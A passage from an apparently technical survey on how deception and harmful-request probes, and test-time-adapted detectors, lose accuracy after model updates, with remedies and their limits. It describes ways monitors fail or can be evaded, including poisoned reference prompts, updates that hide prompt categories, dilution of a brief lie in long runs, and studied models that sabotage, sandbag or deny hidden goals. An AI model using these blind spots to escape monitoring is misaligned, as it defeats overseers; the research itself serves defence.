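For a target of 1%, that means 1,600 examples for an error of ±50% and 40,000 for ±10%. With 1,000 examples, as in Shire and Kim's repair, the error is about ±63%. Their results are close to 1%, but they are averages over many random splits, so an operator who re-sets the threshold once on 1,000 prompts could easily end up with a rate of 0.5% or 1.5%.

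Restoring the false-positive rate does not guarantee the old true-positive rate. In the worst Mistral case, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update and 35.1% afterward with the re-set threshold, compared with the 79.1% it had caught while flagging 15% of benign prompts. On WildGuardMix, the same update reduced detection from 71.3% to 62.6% after the re-set, although AUROC fell by only 0.4 percentage points. AUROC averages over all thresholds, so it can hide a loss among the highest scores, where a strict threshold lies. In the other seven tests of the first group, detection after the re-set was close to its earlier level or better.

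### Carrying the threshold over on live traffic

An operator without stored benign prompts might use ordinary traffic instead. In the repair that Shire and Kim call quantile transfer, the operator sets the new threshold so that the same share of prompts scores above it as before the update. If 14 out of 1,000 prompts scored above the old threshold, 14 out of 1,000 should score above the new one. With 1% harmful prompts before and after the update, this gave a false-positive rate of 0.98% to 1.09%.

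It failed when the share of harmful prompts rose. On Aegis, the true-positive rate fell to 20.5–22.9% when 5% of prompts after the update were harmful, and to 3.7–5.0% when 25% were.

Most of this happens because the repair keeps the number of flags fixed. Before the update, 1,000 prompts contain 990 benign and 10 harmful ones. The probe flags 1% of the benign prompts and, on Aegis, about 40% of the harmful ones, or roughly 10 + 4 = 14 prompts. If the next 1,000 prompts contain 50 harmful ones, the probe can flag at most 14 of them, or 28%, even with no false alarms. With 250 harmful prompts, the limit is 5.6%.

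In general, let p be the harmful share before the update and p′ the harmful share afterwards. The new true-positive rate cannot exceed

((1 − p) · FPR + p · TPR) / p′

where FPR and TPR are the false-positive and true-positive rates before the update. On WildGuardMix, where the probes originally caught about 70% of harmful prompts, the same calculation gives 17 flags per 1,000 prompts and limits of 34% and 6.8%. The measured rates were 31% to 32% and 6.1% to 6.6%, just below those limits.

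Even a probe that ranked every harmful prompt above every benign one would not solve the problem. It would start with about 20 flags per 1,000 prompts, 10 on harmful prompts and 10 on benign ones. If the number of harmful prompts then rose from 10 to 250, it could catch at most 20 of them, or 8%. The number of flags would stay the same, so the operator would see no sign of trouble. For a deception monitor, this rule would fail if a new model version deceived its users more often than the old one.

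### Recomputing the scaling

Another possible repair is to keep the probe's weights and threshold but recompute its scaling statistics, the mean and standard deviation of each activation value, on the new model. When Shire and Kim did this with the probe's original training prompts, about half of them harmful, the false-positive rate returned to between 1.01% and 1.71%. When they used traffic with only 1% harmful prompts, the rate rose to between 4.7% and 9.8% on Aegis and to more than 21% on WildGuardMix. In eight of nine tests, recomputing the statistics from this traffic was worse than leaving the detector unchanged.

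The cause is a mismatch between the two sets of prompts. Suppose a probe reads a single number, with benign prompts centred on 0 and harmful prompts on 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. In balanced training data the mean is 2. The threshold that flags 1% of benign prompts is 2.33, which lies 0.33 above that mean. In traffic with 1% harmful prompts the mean is only 0.04, so a threshold 0.33 above it flags about 36% of benign prompts, even though the model has not changed at all. (This leaves out the change in spread.)

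If the new data contain a larger share of harmful prompts than the original data, the detector makes the opposite error and misses more harmful prompts, because the mean moves towards them and all scores fall. Recomputing the scaling is therefore safe only if the share of harmful prompts stays the same, and keeping it the same requires labelled examples.

### Contaminated stored prompts

Re-setting the threshold on stored benign prompts avoids these problems only if the prompts really are benign. When Shire and Kim included ten high-scoring harmful prompts in a set of 1,000, the re-set detector caught only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts, compared with 35% to 72% when the set was clean.

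In the earlier calculations, 1% contamination had little effect on the averages and standard deviations. A threshold is more fragile because it depends on the few highest scores. The rule allows ten of 1,000 reference prompts to score at or above the threshold. If ten harmful prompts outscore all the benign ones, they fill all ten places, and the new threshold lies above every benign prompt in the set. A threshold with a 1% target therefore has what statisticians call a breakdown point of about 1%. Conformal tests, which rank each new score against a stored reference, similarly depend on a clean reference.

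These were the harmful prompts that the probe scored highest, so the result applies to deliberate tampering. Ten harmful prompts included by accident would do less damage. On Aegis, about four of them would normally score above the correct threshold, raising the new threshold only enough to exclude about four more prompts. The main protection is to check the stored prompts and restrict who can change them.

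Re-setting the threshold is also harder for a deception detector, because whether an answer is deceptive depends on the model as well as the prompt. A request for a bomb recipe is harmful whichever model receives it, and a question about cooking is harmless, but an updated model might answer the cooking question deceptively. Some of the activations from the stored prompts would then be anomalies, so the operator would have to check the new model's answers as well as the prompts before re-setting the threshold.

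### Realigning the activations

Moving the threshold cannot repair a probe that has become worse at ranking inputs. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) reports many such probes. Duan trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B to recognise harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations and prompts that a model should refuse, then tested the unchanged probes on modified versions of the same models.

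*Quantisation*, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, did little damage. It reduced AUROC by at least five percentage points in 1.9% of 840 tests and never brought it below 70%. Fine-tuning with LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to the weights, reduced AUROC by at least five points in 43% of tests and brought it below 70% in 13.75% of tests. Probes for personal information were the most fragile, with large falls in 57% of all their tests, compared with 8% for the refusal probes.

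The activations usually still contained the information the probe needed. In a sample of 42 tests, a probe retrained on the modified model recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. This suggests that fine-tuning had moved the relevant direction without removing it, so Duan tried to move the activations back.

He ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, which gave him pairs of activations. From these he fitted a matrix A that converts each new activation into an approximation of the old one. The original probe h then reads the converted activation:

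score = h(A · new activation)

Duan tried this *realignment* in 216 cases. In 105 of them, the probe had not deteriorated enough to need repair, and realignment repaired it in the other 111. For personal information, it restored AUROC to between 85.3% and 86.1%, compared with 85.5% on the original model. Shuffling the pairs made the results much worse, so the repair depended on matching each new activation with the right old one.

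Duan's standard for success was lenient, however, because a repair counted if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or raised AUROC above 70%. He also measured the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate, which had fallen by a median of 10 percentage points for the harmful-request probes across all updates. That measure assumes a threshold chosen to fit the new scores, so it doesn't show how many benign prompts the old threshold would flag.

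Shire and Kim tested realignment without changing the old threshold. Duan does not specify how he fitted the matrix, so they tried two methods. With ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, the false-positive rate was wrong by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests. With a method that can only rotate or reflect the activations around their mean, it was wrong by that much in 13 of 27. None of these probes had lost much AUROC before realignment, so the tests provide little evidence about how well realignment repairs a poor ranking. But they show that an operator who realigns the activations should still measure the false-positive rate and re-set the threshold if necessary.

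It is unclear why Duan's probes lost so much more ranking ability than Shire and Kim's. Shire and Kim's own LoRA fine-tunes reduced AUROC by a median of about 0.9 percentage points, against Duan's 3.7. The two studies used different models, data and amounts of training, and nobody has tested which difference matters.

Realignment was much less sensitive to contamination. Adding high-scoring harmful prompts, up to 1% of the data, changed the false-positive rate by a factor of two or more in only five of 162 tests. This may be because realignment doesn't assume that its prompts are benign. It pairs a harmful prompt's new activation with its old one, which the probe already treats as harmful.

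That protection could disappear if the model's behaviour changes. Suppose the old model answered a set of questions honestly and the new one answers them deceptively. Realignment would pair the new, deceptive activations with old, honest ones. If such pairs were common enough, the fitted matrix could convert signs of deception into activations that the probe classifies as normal. Neither study tested this, because the probes in their main experiments detected properties of the prompt. In an additional test of 12 cases, Duan placed probes on the model's responses, and AUROC fell by 8.2 percentage points after fine-tuning, compared with 3.0 for probes on the prompts.

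An alternative is to train the probe from the start on features that are less tied to one version of the model. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each activation by its angles to the activations of several hundred fixed example prompts, called anchors. The angle between activations u and v is

arccos(u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖))

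If an update rotates all the activations together, these angles stay the same. After an update, the operator only has to run the anchors through the new model, without labelling any data. Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on examples of refusals and found that these probes kept their AUROC better than ordinary probes.

The method can fail when models differ more widely. A probe trained on other models to predict whether a mathematical solution would be correct reached an AUROC of only 52% on GPT-OSS-20B, while a probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself reached about 79%. The information was present in that model, but its relation to the anchors had changed. AUROC measures ranking and does not test a threshold, so a portable probe also needs its threshold checked on every new model.

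### Testing with labelled harmful prompts

Testing a probe on benign prompts can reveal a change in its false-positive rate, but not how many harmful prompts it still catches. Shire and Kim found that someone who controls a model update can hide a category of harmful prompts from a probe without triggering the label-free checks. They detected the failure by testing the probe on a held-out set of labelled harmful prompts.

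The held-out set contained 47 to 99 prompts from each of three categories. For each category, Shire and Kim compared the share of prompts the probe flagged before and after an update. In eight cases in their stronger setting, the hidden category's true-positive rate fell by at least 10 percentage points at both the old threshold and the re-set one. The labelled check raised an alarm in all eight. It raised none in 603 comparisons with harmless updates, but Shire and Kim had chosen its alarm level to ensure this.

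They added the check after seeing the results of the manipulation, and they didn't test it against anyone trying to evade it. It protects only the categories it contains, and only while the prompts remain secret. With 47 prompts, a fall of 10 percentage points is about five more missed detections, so a set of this size can reveal a large loss but only roughly estimate its size.

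## Retraining deception probes on labelled examples

Labelled examples can train a deception probe as well as test it. Retraining on them avoids the usual cause of erasure, which is assuming that new data are normal. But people can label only the kinds of deception that someone has already found or staged, so the value of retraining depends heavily on whether the probe also catches other kinds.

### From an instruction pair to a score

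Deception is hard to label in ordinary traffic because a false statement may be an honest mistake, so researchers often elicit it deliberately. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses an *instruction pair*, which is two system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation), one asking for honesty and the other for deception. In the default pair, one prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other tells it to pretend to be a deceptive person doing the same.

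After each prompt, they fill in the model's response with the same factual statement, for example that the blue whale is the largest mammal. The response is identical in both cases, so any difference in its activations comes from the prompt. They leave out the last five tokens, which often contain the word that makes the statement true or false. This pushes the probe to learn the effect of the instruction rather than to recognise false facts.

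Each remaining token becomes a training example, labelled by the prompt that preceded it. Logistic regression then finds weights w and a constant b that give a token with activations xₜ the score

sₜ = w · xₜ + b

A higher score means that the token more probably followed the deceptive prompt. Like the simplest Gemini probes, this one judges a new response by averaging over its n tokens:

S = (1/n) Σₜ sₜ

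About 200 facts are enough to train a deception probe. But the labels record only which instruction the model received, so researchers have to test whether the probe also detects real deception.

### One probe for all deception, or one for each kind

Natarajan's team trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instruction pair, the set of facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, while none of the other three factors explained more than 2.7%. When the team repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%. These percentages partly reflect how widely the team varied each factor, but they suggest that adding facts on new subjects would do little for a probe, and that changing the kind of deception the prompt requests matters much more.

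The team then wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception, including white lies, concealment and forgery, and tested the probes on ten datasets. The default probe had an average AUROC of 68.9%. The best single probe, chosen on 150 separate examples, reached 72.1%, 3.2 percentage points above the default. Choosing the best probe separately for each dataset raised the average to 79.7%, 10.8 points above the default.

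The larger gain is an upper limit because the researchers picked each winning probe on the same labelled data they used to report its score. An operator does not know in advance which kind of deception will occur, and part of the best probe's lead over the many others is luck. When Natarajan and colleagues split each dataset in half, the probe that won on one half also won on the other in 45% of cases. Chance would give about 6% with 16 probes, so part of the advantage is real.

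They also created a test set for each of the 16 kinds of deception, so they knew beforehand which probe matched each set. The matching probe beat the default one on 12 sets and ranked among the top three on eight. Knowing the kind of deception often helps, but on four sets the matching probe was no better than the default.

Training on labels from the test dataset helped far more. Probes trained on 80% of a dataset and tested on the rest scored at least 99.3% on nine of the ten datasets. Quirks of each dataset may explain some of that performance, but the scores show that the activations contained usable information and that the instruction-pair probes failed to transfer. The default probe scored 37.4%, worse than guessing, on one set of questions that pressured models to deny known facts. In one example, it flagged a truthful answer from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson, perhaps because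 honesty did not fit the role.

### A larger collection of falsehoods

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, tried to build one probe that works broadly. They collected 163,016 labelled transcripts in 28 families, each with its own format or topic. About three-quarters take an existing conversation and add a follow-up question, such as whether the assistant answered accurately, and a reply that is either true or false. Others come from deception games or from models under pressure to lie. Using another AI model as the judge, the team estimates that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

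They made labelling feasible by narrowing the target to statements that the model has reason to know are false. In the training data, the contradicting evidence usually appears earlier in the conversation, such as in a tool's output. The label then depends only on the text, so developers can run the same transcripts through each new model version and train a fresh probe on its activations, though each probe still needs its own threshold. The narrower target excludes misleading statements that are literally true.

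All four probes read six layers of the model. A linear probe and a small neural network each use one token. A covariance probe measures how activations vary together across many tokens, and an *axial probe* is a small transformer that combines information across tokens and layers. In most tests, the researchers add a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compare the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". Comparing the scores cancels out anything in the conversation that raises both equally. Asking the question also turns hidden conduct into a statement that is true or false.

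The sabotage tests used two collections of agent tasks, SHADE-Arena and BashArena, in which some agents had secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task. In one run, the user asked an agent to repay friends after a holiday, and the agent also scheduled a payment of 5,000, labelled as resort fees, to another account. The best AUROC was 98.7% on SHADE-Arena and 98.0% on BashArena, compared with 97.7% and 97.6% for the strongest language models that read the agents' actions but not their private reasoning.

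The probes' advantage was larger at a strict threshold. With Qwen3.5-397B as the agent, the covariance probe flagged 73% of the steps from the start of the sabotage onwards, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The same model flagged 30% when it read transcripts of its own actions. But the best type of probe varied from model to model, even though all the probes had the same training transcripts:

| Probe | Sabotage steps flagged, Nemotron-3 Ultra | Sabotage steps flagged, Kimi K3 |
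|---|---|---|
| Linear | 45.6% | 16.4% |
| Small neural network | 39.2% | 30.5% |
| Covariance | 29.1% | 64.5% |
| Axial | 29.9% | 61.2% |

An operator who chose the probe from its results on one model could therefore lose more than half of the detections on another. The researchers also set each threshold on the same harmless steps they used to measure the false-positive rate, which an operator facing new traffic cannot do. Honest Qwen runs averaged about 31 steps, so even a true false-positive rate of 1% per step would produce roughly one false alarm for every three runs.

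Training on more transcripts generally helped, but drawing them from more families made little difference. On Qwen3.5-397B, drawing 39,000 transcripts from 28 families instead of 14 changed AUROC by at most half a percentage point. The probes may have learned a signal common to most falsehoods, or the families may resemble one another, since most share the follow-up format.

### Models that deny a hidden goal

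In a harder test, Hollinsworth and colleagues asked models about goals they had acquired in training. They used seven models from *Did you lie?*, in which Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) had trained models to behave in a hidden way and deny it when asked, and added one of their own. Reading the text helps little here, because the same denial is a lie from one model and true from another.

The axial probe's AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% on five of the eight models. But at a false-positive rate of 2%, it caught a median of only 40% of the lies. It also did not clearly outperform asking the model whether it had responded truthfully and comparing the probabilities of the two possible answers, which takes much less work. That method had a median AUROC of 91.3%, against 90.8% for the probe.

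The lowest AUROC, 63%, came from a model trained to do badly on mathematics questions in English. It rose to 93% when the conversation already contained an example of this behaviour. Hollinsworth's team suggests that without such a reminder, the model may not believe that it has the goal. Even if this is right, the probe also missed available information, since asking the model directly gave 72% and a language model trained to interpret activations reached 80%.

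The eighth model promoted a fictional cloud company, but only to business customers. The probe flagged 94% of the model's false denials to those customers. It flagged 2% of the denials to free users, which was arguably correct because the model had no goal of promoting the company to them. An auditor who posed only as a free user would have found almost nothing.

### Longer prompts and disguised attacks

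A probe can miss a behaviour that is well represented in its labelled examples if the behaviour appears in a new format. Kramár and colleagues studied this by hiding requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens.

Averaging token scores fails when a long prompt contains only a short harmful passage, because the harmless tokens dilute the passage's score. Suppose a harmful passage of 100 tokens scores 5 per token, all other tokens score −1, and the threshold is 0. In a prompt of 300 tokens, the average is 1, so the probe flags it. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, has the same problem when a vast number of harmless tokens share the weight.

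Taking the highest token score would avoid dilution, but in a longer prompt, a harmless token is more likely to score high. The probe that Kramár's team selected computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. The table compares this probe with three others.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
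|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Ten-token windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 35.5% |

Training on labelled long prompts solved the length problem but took 22 times the resources. The ten-token windows did nearly as well without those prompts, so developers who know how the inputs will change can use a better way of combining scores instead of labels.

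Neither remedy helped much against disguised attacks, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten each request as part of a story. Even though all four probes were trained on labelled multi-turn attacks, each missed at least a quarter of the new ones.

These miss rates were measured on cyberattack prompts, so they are weak evidence of how often a probe would miss deception. But the dilution results from averaging, so it would also affect a deception probe that averages over a long agent run containing one brief lie.

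### Staged deception and deception in use

In most of the labelled deception so far, researchers had told the model to deceive or trained it to. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared this with lies that Llama-3.1-70B told without being instructed to, in scenarios that gave it a reason to lie. A probe trained on the uninstructed lies had an AUROC of 99.9% on instructed ones. The best probe trained on instructed lies had an AUROC of 91.8% on uninstructed ones, compared with 98.1% for a probe trained on uninstructed lies.

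The probe transferred much worse when it also had to name the kind of deception. After training on instructed examples, it correctly identified only 16% of uninstructed fabrications and 39% of uninstructed omissions. Luikham studied one model in scenarios written by another model, so the gap may be larger or smaller in real use.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a larger gap. Its detector separated prompted lies from truthful responses almost perfectly, but at its working threshold it flagged only 9% of spontaneous lies from a model with 8 billion parameters and 2% from one with 70 billion. A test set that combines both kinds of lie can hide this failure. Only 122 of the larger model's 2,928 deceptive test responses were spontaneous, so a detector that caught every prompted lie and 2% of the spontaneous ones would still catch 96% of all deceptive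 responses.

However, labels from artificial conversations can transfer to some falsehoods that arise without staging. Hollinsworth's team tested models developed in China on politically sensitive questions, which the models often answered falsely without being told to lie. All four probes had an AUROC of at least 98% on every model except the smallest. The test was easier because the team counted only answers that a judge rated as clearly deceptive or fully truthful.

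### How correct labels can still cause an erasure

Labels constrain how a probe treats only those inputs that resemble the labelled ones. Suppose a probe adds two scores, a (high for outright lies) and b (high for evasive answers), and flags any total of at least 2. Evasive answers have a = 0 and b = 3, so the probe flags them. Then users start asking for legal advice, and the model's carefully qualified replies have a = 0 and b = 2. The probe flags these harmless replies too.

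The operator labels the legal replies as harmless, adds some outright lies with a = 3 and b = 0, and retrains the probe from scratch on these examples alone. In the new data, b is high only in harmless replies, so the probe learns a negative weight for b. Evasive answers now score even lower than the legal replies, so the probe no longer flags them, even though every label was correct.

Including the old evasive answers in the training data would prevent this, since a threshold of 2.5 on the original total separates all three groups. An operator who retrains a probe should therefore keep the labelled examples of every known kind, even kinds that have not appeared recently. That does not help if the probe was catching evasive answers by luck and nobody had ever labelled any. Testing would not reveal the erasure either, because the test set would contain no evasive answers.

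Developers can estimate this risk by leaving one known kind of deception out of training and measuring how much of it the probe still catches. Repeating this for each known kind shows how well the probe transfers between kinds that people have staged or discovered. Other kinds may be less like these, so the test probably underestimates the risk.

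## Networks that adapt to each batch of inputs

Collecting labels takes time, and a detector can make many mistakes in the meantime. *Test-time adaptation* avoids the wait by updating a network on each batch of unlabelled inputs as it arrives.

Most experiments on networks that adapt to each batch use image classifiers, tested on images with noise, blur or fog that was absent from their training data. The anomalies are pictures of things outside the network's classes, and the usual detector flags an input when the network's prediction is not confident. Adaptation takes two basic forms, and both can hide anomalies. One recomputes the averages and spreads of values inside the network, and the other trains the network to be more confident.

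### Recomputing statistics from the batch

Many image networks contain *batch normalisation* layers, which rescale each internal value z:

z′ = γ(z − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of that value, γ and β are learned weights, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. An ordinary network keeps the μ and σ² from its training data. The simplest form of test-time adaptation replaces them with the mean and variance of the current batch. If fog lowers every value by the same amount, subtracting the new mean cancels the change.

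The rescaling cancels a change caused by anomalies just as well. If every input in a batch is an anomaly with values 8 higher than normal, the rescaled values look normal.

A single anomaly also affects the rest of its batch. Suppose five inputs have the values 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 9. Their mean is 2.6 and their standard deviation is 3.2. If the training data had a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the last value would be 80 standard deviations above the mean by the training statistics, but it is only 2 above by the batch's own. The four ordinary values are normalized to about −0.5 instead of around 0.

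Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, tested how well an attacker could exploit this dependence. They added malicious images to batches of 200 to make the network give one unaltered image a wrong label of their choice. On ImageNet-C, a large collection of photographs with added noise, blur and weather effects, the attack succeeded with ten malicious images in at least 92.8% of trials against each of six adaptation methods. On CIFAR-10-C, which has smaller pictures in ten classes, it succeeded in about a quarter of trials with ten malicious images and in 83% to 93% with 40. The attacker knew the network's weights and could see the rest of the batch, access that an outsider usually would not have.

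Methods that adapt to one input at a time avoid this problem, but Wu's team notes that they usually perform worse. Mixing the batch statistics with the original training statistics helped, especially in networks trained to resist small malicious changes, but attacks using more malicious images could still succeed.

### What a median repairs

*MedBN* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the mean in each normalisation layer with the median, which extreme values cannot shift far unless they form a majority. In the example, the median is 1.0, so the four ordinary values return to about 0.

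The table shows how often an attack on a chosen image succeeded, and how many harmless images the network misclassified when nobody attacked it.

| Images and malicious share | Attack success, mean | Attack success, median | Error without attack, mean | Error without attack, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, 20% | 83.9% | 19.2% | 14.9% | 15.2% |
| CIFAR-100-C, 20% | 91.8% | 2.8% | 40.1% | 40.8% |
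| ImageNet-C, 10% | 97.8% | 0.4% | 66.6% | 69.6% |

Performance drops slightly on the two CIFAR collections and by about three percentage points on ImageNet-C. The protection also weakens well before malicious images become a majority. When they made up 40% of each CIFAR-10-C batch, the attack succeeded in 38% of trials, compared with 99% with the ordinary mean.

MedBN does more to protect the other inputs in a batch than to make the anomaly stand out. It still computes the spread by averaging squared distances, now measured from the median, and the value of 9 inflates that average. In the example the spread is 3.6, so the anomaly lies 2.2 spreads from the median, barely farther out than before. Park's team also tried the median absolute deviation as the measure of spread, which would leave the anomaly many spreads from the median. They found that it defended well but substantially reduced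 performance. Their tests measured the classification of harmless images, so they don't show how well MedBN would keep unfamiliar images detectable.

Transformer language models normally normalise each token separately, so other users' inputs cannot change a prediction in this way. Li and Shelhamer (2026), in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, found a similar advantage in images. Using an adaptation method called SAR, they raised the share of unknown classes from 25% to 75%. Accuracy on known classes fell from 30% to 18% in a network with batch normalisation, but stayed between 54% and 56% in a vision transformer. The two networks differ in other ways too, so normalisation may not explain the whole gap. A safety detector that standardises a language model's activations using each new batch would again make predictions that depend on other users' inputs.

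### Training the network to be more confident

The other basic form of adaptation changes weights. Its best-known version, Tent, recomputes the batch statistics and also adjusts γ and β to reduce the *entropy* of the network's predictions:

H(p) = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over the probabilities the network gives each class. Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. Tent assumes that every input belongs to a known class. When that is true, making the network more confident often makes its predictions more accurate.

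Suppose a detector flags any input whose most likely class has a probability below 0.6. It flags an unfamiliar input with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which have an entropy of 1.03. If Tent's updates change the probabilities to 0.8, 0.12 and 0.08, the entropy falls to 0.64 and the input passes, even though the network has not learned what the input is.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the ID-OOD Tradeoff in Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, explain why this affects unfamiliar inputs as well as familiar ones. The network's score for class y is

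‖W_y‖ · ‖a‖ · cos θ_y

where W_y is a fixed vector of weights for the class, a is the input's feature vector, and θ_y is the angle between them. A network can become more confident by turning a towards the right class, but also by simply making a longer. Doubling its length in the example would raise the highest probability from 50% to 66% without changing its direction. Zhao's team found that entropy minimisation did lengthen the feature vectors of all inputs.

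Tent can also damage the ranking, which a new threshold can't repair. Li and Shelhamer tested it on batches in which half the images came from CIFAR-10-C and half were equally distorted photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten known classes. Tent raised accuracy on the known classes from 81.7% to 85.3%, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed that AUROC for spotting the house numbers fell from 77.9% to 70.0%.

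In that test, Li and Shelhamer restored the original network whenever the type of distortion changed. Hu, Bian and colleagues (2026) tested Tent without such resets in *Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, and it reduced AUROC to 67.8% and accuracy to 79.1%. The two tests also used different batch sizes, but the comparison suggests that resets protect accuracy more than they protect detection.

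Recomputing only the batch statistics raised AUROC to 80.4% in Hu's test, even though half of every batch was anomalous. Correcting for the distortion probably mattered more than the contamination. Tent includes the same correction, so its additional weight updates caused the loss.

The damage also depends on the kind of anomalies and their share of the data. When Li and Shelhamer replaced the house numbers with pictures from CIFAR-100-C, which look more like the known classes, Tent changed AUROC by less than one percentage point. On ImageNet-C, Tent's AUROC was 45% when a quarter of the images were unknown and 39% when three-quarters were, compared with 43.5% for the unadapted network. All three figures are below the 50% expected from guessing, so they are weak evidence about a detector that works. Tests in which at least half the data is anomalous are also much harsher than ordinary chatbot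 traffic.

Entropy minimisation could also erase the anomalies a deception probe should flag, though by a slightly different mechanism. A probe has only two classes, and Tent's objective pushes each score towards 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. If the threshold is 0.3, the probe flags an answer that scores 0.4. Lowering the entropy could move that score to 0.2, and the probe would no longer flag the answer.

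### Raising confidence only on familiar inputs

*Open-set* methods try to keep Tent's gains while allowing for unknown classes. UniEnt, which *Unified Entropy Optimization for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) introduced, sorts each batch into inputs that look known and inputs that look unknown. It then minimises

L = H_known − λ₁H_unknown − λ₂H(p̄)

The first two terms are the average entropies of the two groups, p̄ is the average prediction, and λ₁ and λ₂ are adjustable weights. The network therefore becomes more confident on the first group and less confident on the second. The last term discourages it from putting every input in the same class.

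In *Towards Robust Multimodal Open-set Test-time Adaptation via Adaptive Entropy-aware Optimization*, Dong, Chatzi and Fink (2025) replace the sorting step with a smooth weight, tanh(β(H − α)). Their method raises a prediction's entropy, H, when it is above α, lowers it when it is below α, and barely changes it near α. They found that detection was better when the entropy gap between unknown and known inputs was larger, and that Tent narrowed this gap by lowering the entropy of both.

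These methods amplify the detector's initial confidence or uncertainty. On a scale from 0 to 1, the prediction of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has an entropy of 0.94, so with α = 0.8 the method would make the anomaly easier to see. An anomaly with an initial prediction of 0.8, 0.12 and 0.08 has an entropy of 0.58, so the same rule would make it even harder to see.

Zhao and colleagues tried several ways of sorting known from unknown images. Even when they used the correct answers to choose the best possible entropy threshold, accuracy was 76% on CIFAR-10-C and 60% on Tiny-ImageNet-C, where guessing would give about 50%.

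Hu's team therefore combines two scores in a method called UAPA. One measures how well an input's features match the nearest known class, using a copy of the original network whose weights stay fixed. The other measures the adapting network's uncertainty. Removing the fixed copy's score reduced average AUROC on the two CIFAR collections from 94.7% to 87.8%.

The table shows AUROC in Hu's tests. For the last column, the researchers treated a fifth of the classes in the CIFAR collections as unknown.

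| Method | House numbers as anomalies | Similar classes as anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 77.9% | 46.8% |
| Batch statistics only | 80.4% | 62.1% |
| Tent | 67.8% | 61.2% |
| UniEnt | 92.2% | 62.2% |
| UAPA | 96.2% | 64.3% |

House numbers are easy to tell from animals and vehicles, and the two open-set methods detect them very well. When the anomalies resemble the known classes, every kind of adaptation beats the unadapted network, but even UAPA ranks a random pair correctly less than two-thirds of the time. Deception that resembles honest conversation is probably closer to this harder case.

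The published figures also vary between research groups. Zhao's method, ROSETTA, rewards feature vectors for pointing in the right direction and shortens those of suspected anomalies. Its AUROC on the house numbers was 93.8% in tests by Zhao's team but 85.1% in tests by Hu's team.

Li and Shelhamer found a simpler change that helps without any sorting. Most classifiers force the class probabilities to add up to 1, so the network has to favour some class. They gave each class an independent probability instead, so all of them can be low. Lowering the entropy can then push a doubtful input towards "none of these". This change raised Tent's AUROC on the house numbers from 70.0% to 83.0% and reduced its accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. On ImageNet-R, a collection of cartoons, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects, it raised AUROC from 51% to 57% but reduced accuracy from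 41% to 33%.

### Adapting to a new road without hiding obstacles

Some methods adapt to an input's setting while looking for anomalies within it, rather than treating the whole input as known or unknown. *ATTA* (Gao, Yan and He, 2023) does this for road scenes. Its network labels each pixel with a class such as road, car or building, and the anomalies are the pixels of unfamiliar objects, such as animals or rocks.

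ATTA first estimates whether the whole image comes from a new setting. It compares the mean and spread of the image's internal values with those from training, adds up the differences over all normalisation layers, and converts the total into a probability P. The new mean in each layer is

μ̂ = P · μ_image + (1 − P) · μ_training

and ATTA mixes the variances in the same way. A familiar street therefore keeps nearly all of the training statistics, while a foggy one gets mostly its own.

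ATTA then fits two bell curves to the anomaly scores of the image's pixels and takes the curve with higher scores to represent unfamiliar objects. It minimises entropy with "anomaly" as an additional class, so the network becomes more confident that pixels clearly belonging to that curve are anomalies, instead of more confident that they are road or car. ATTA ignores pixels that fall between the two curves and starts again from the original network for each image.

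Gao and colleagues tested it with PEBAL, an existing anomaly detector, on street scenes to which the dataset's creators had added unfamiliar objects. Gao's team also made a version of these scenes with smog, colour changes and blur. The table includes average precision, which is more sensitive than AUROC to false alarms when anomalies are rare.

| Method | AUROC, original | AUROC, distorted | Average precision, original | Average precision, distorted |
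|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBAL, frozen | 99.6% | 67.6% | 92.1% | 57.0% |
| With batch statistics | 99.3% | 99.0% | 86.5% | 82.0% |
| With Tent | 99.0% | 98.9% | 82.4% | 81.4% |
| With ATTA | 99.7% | 99.2% | 93.6% | 87.1% |

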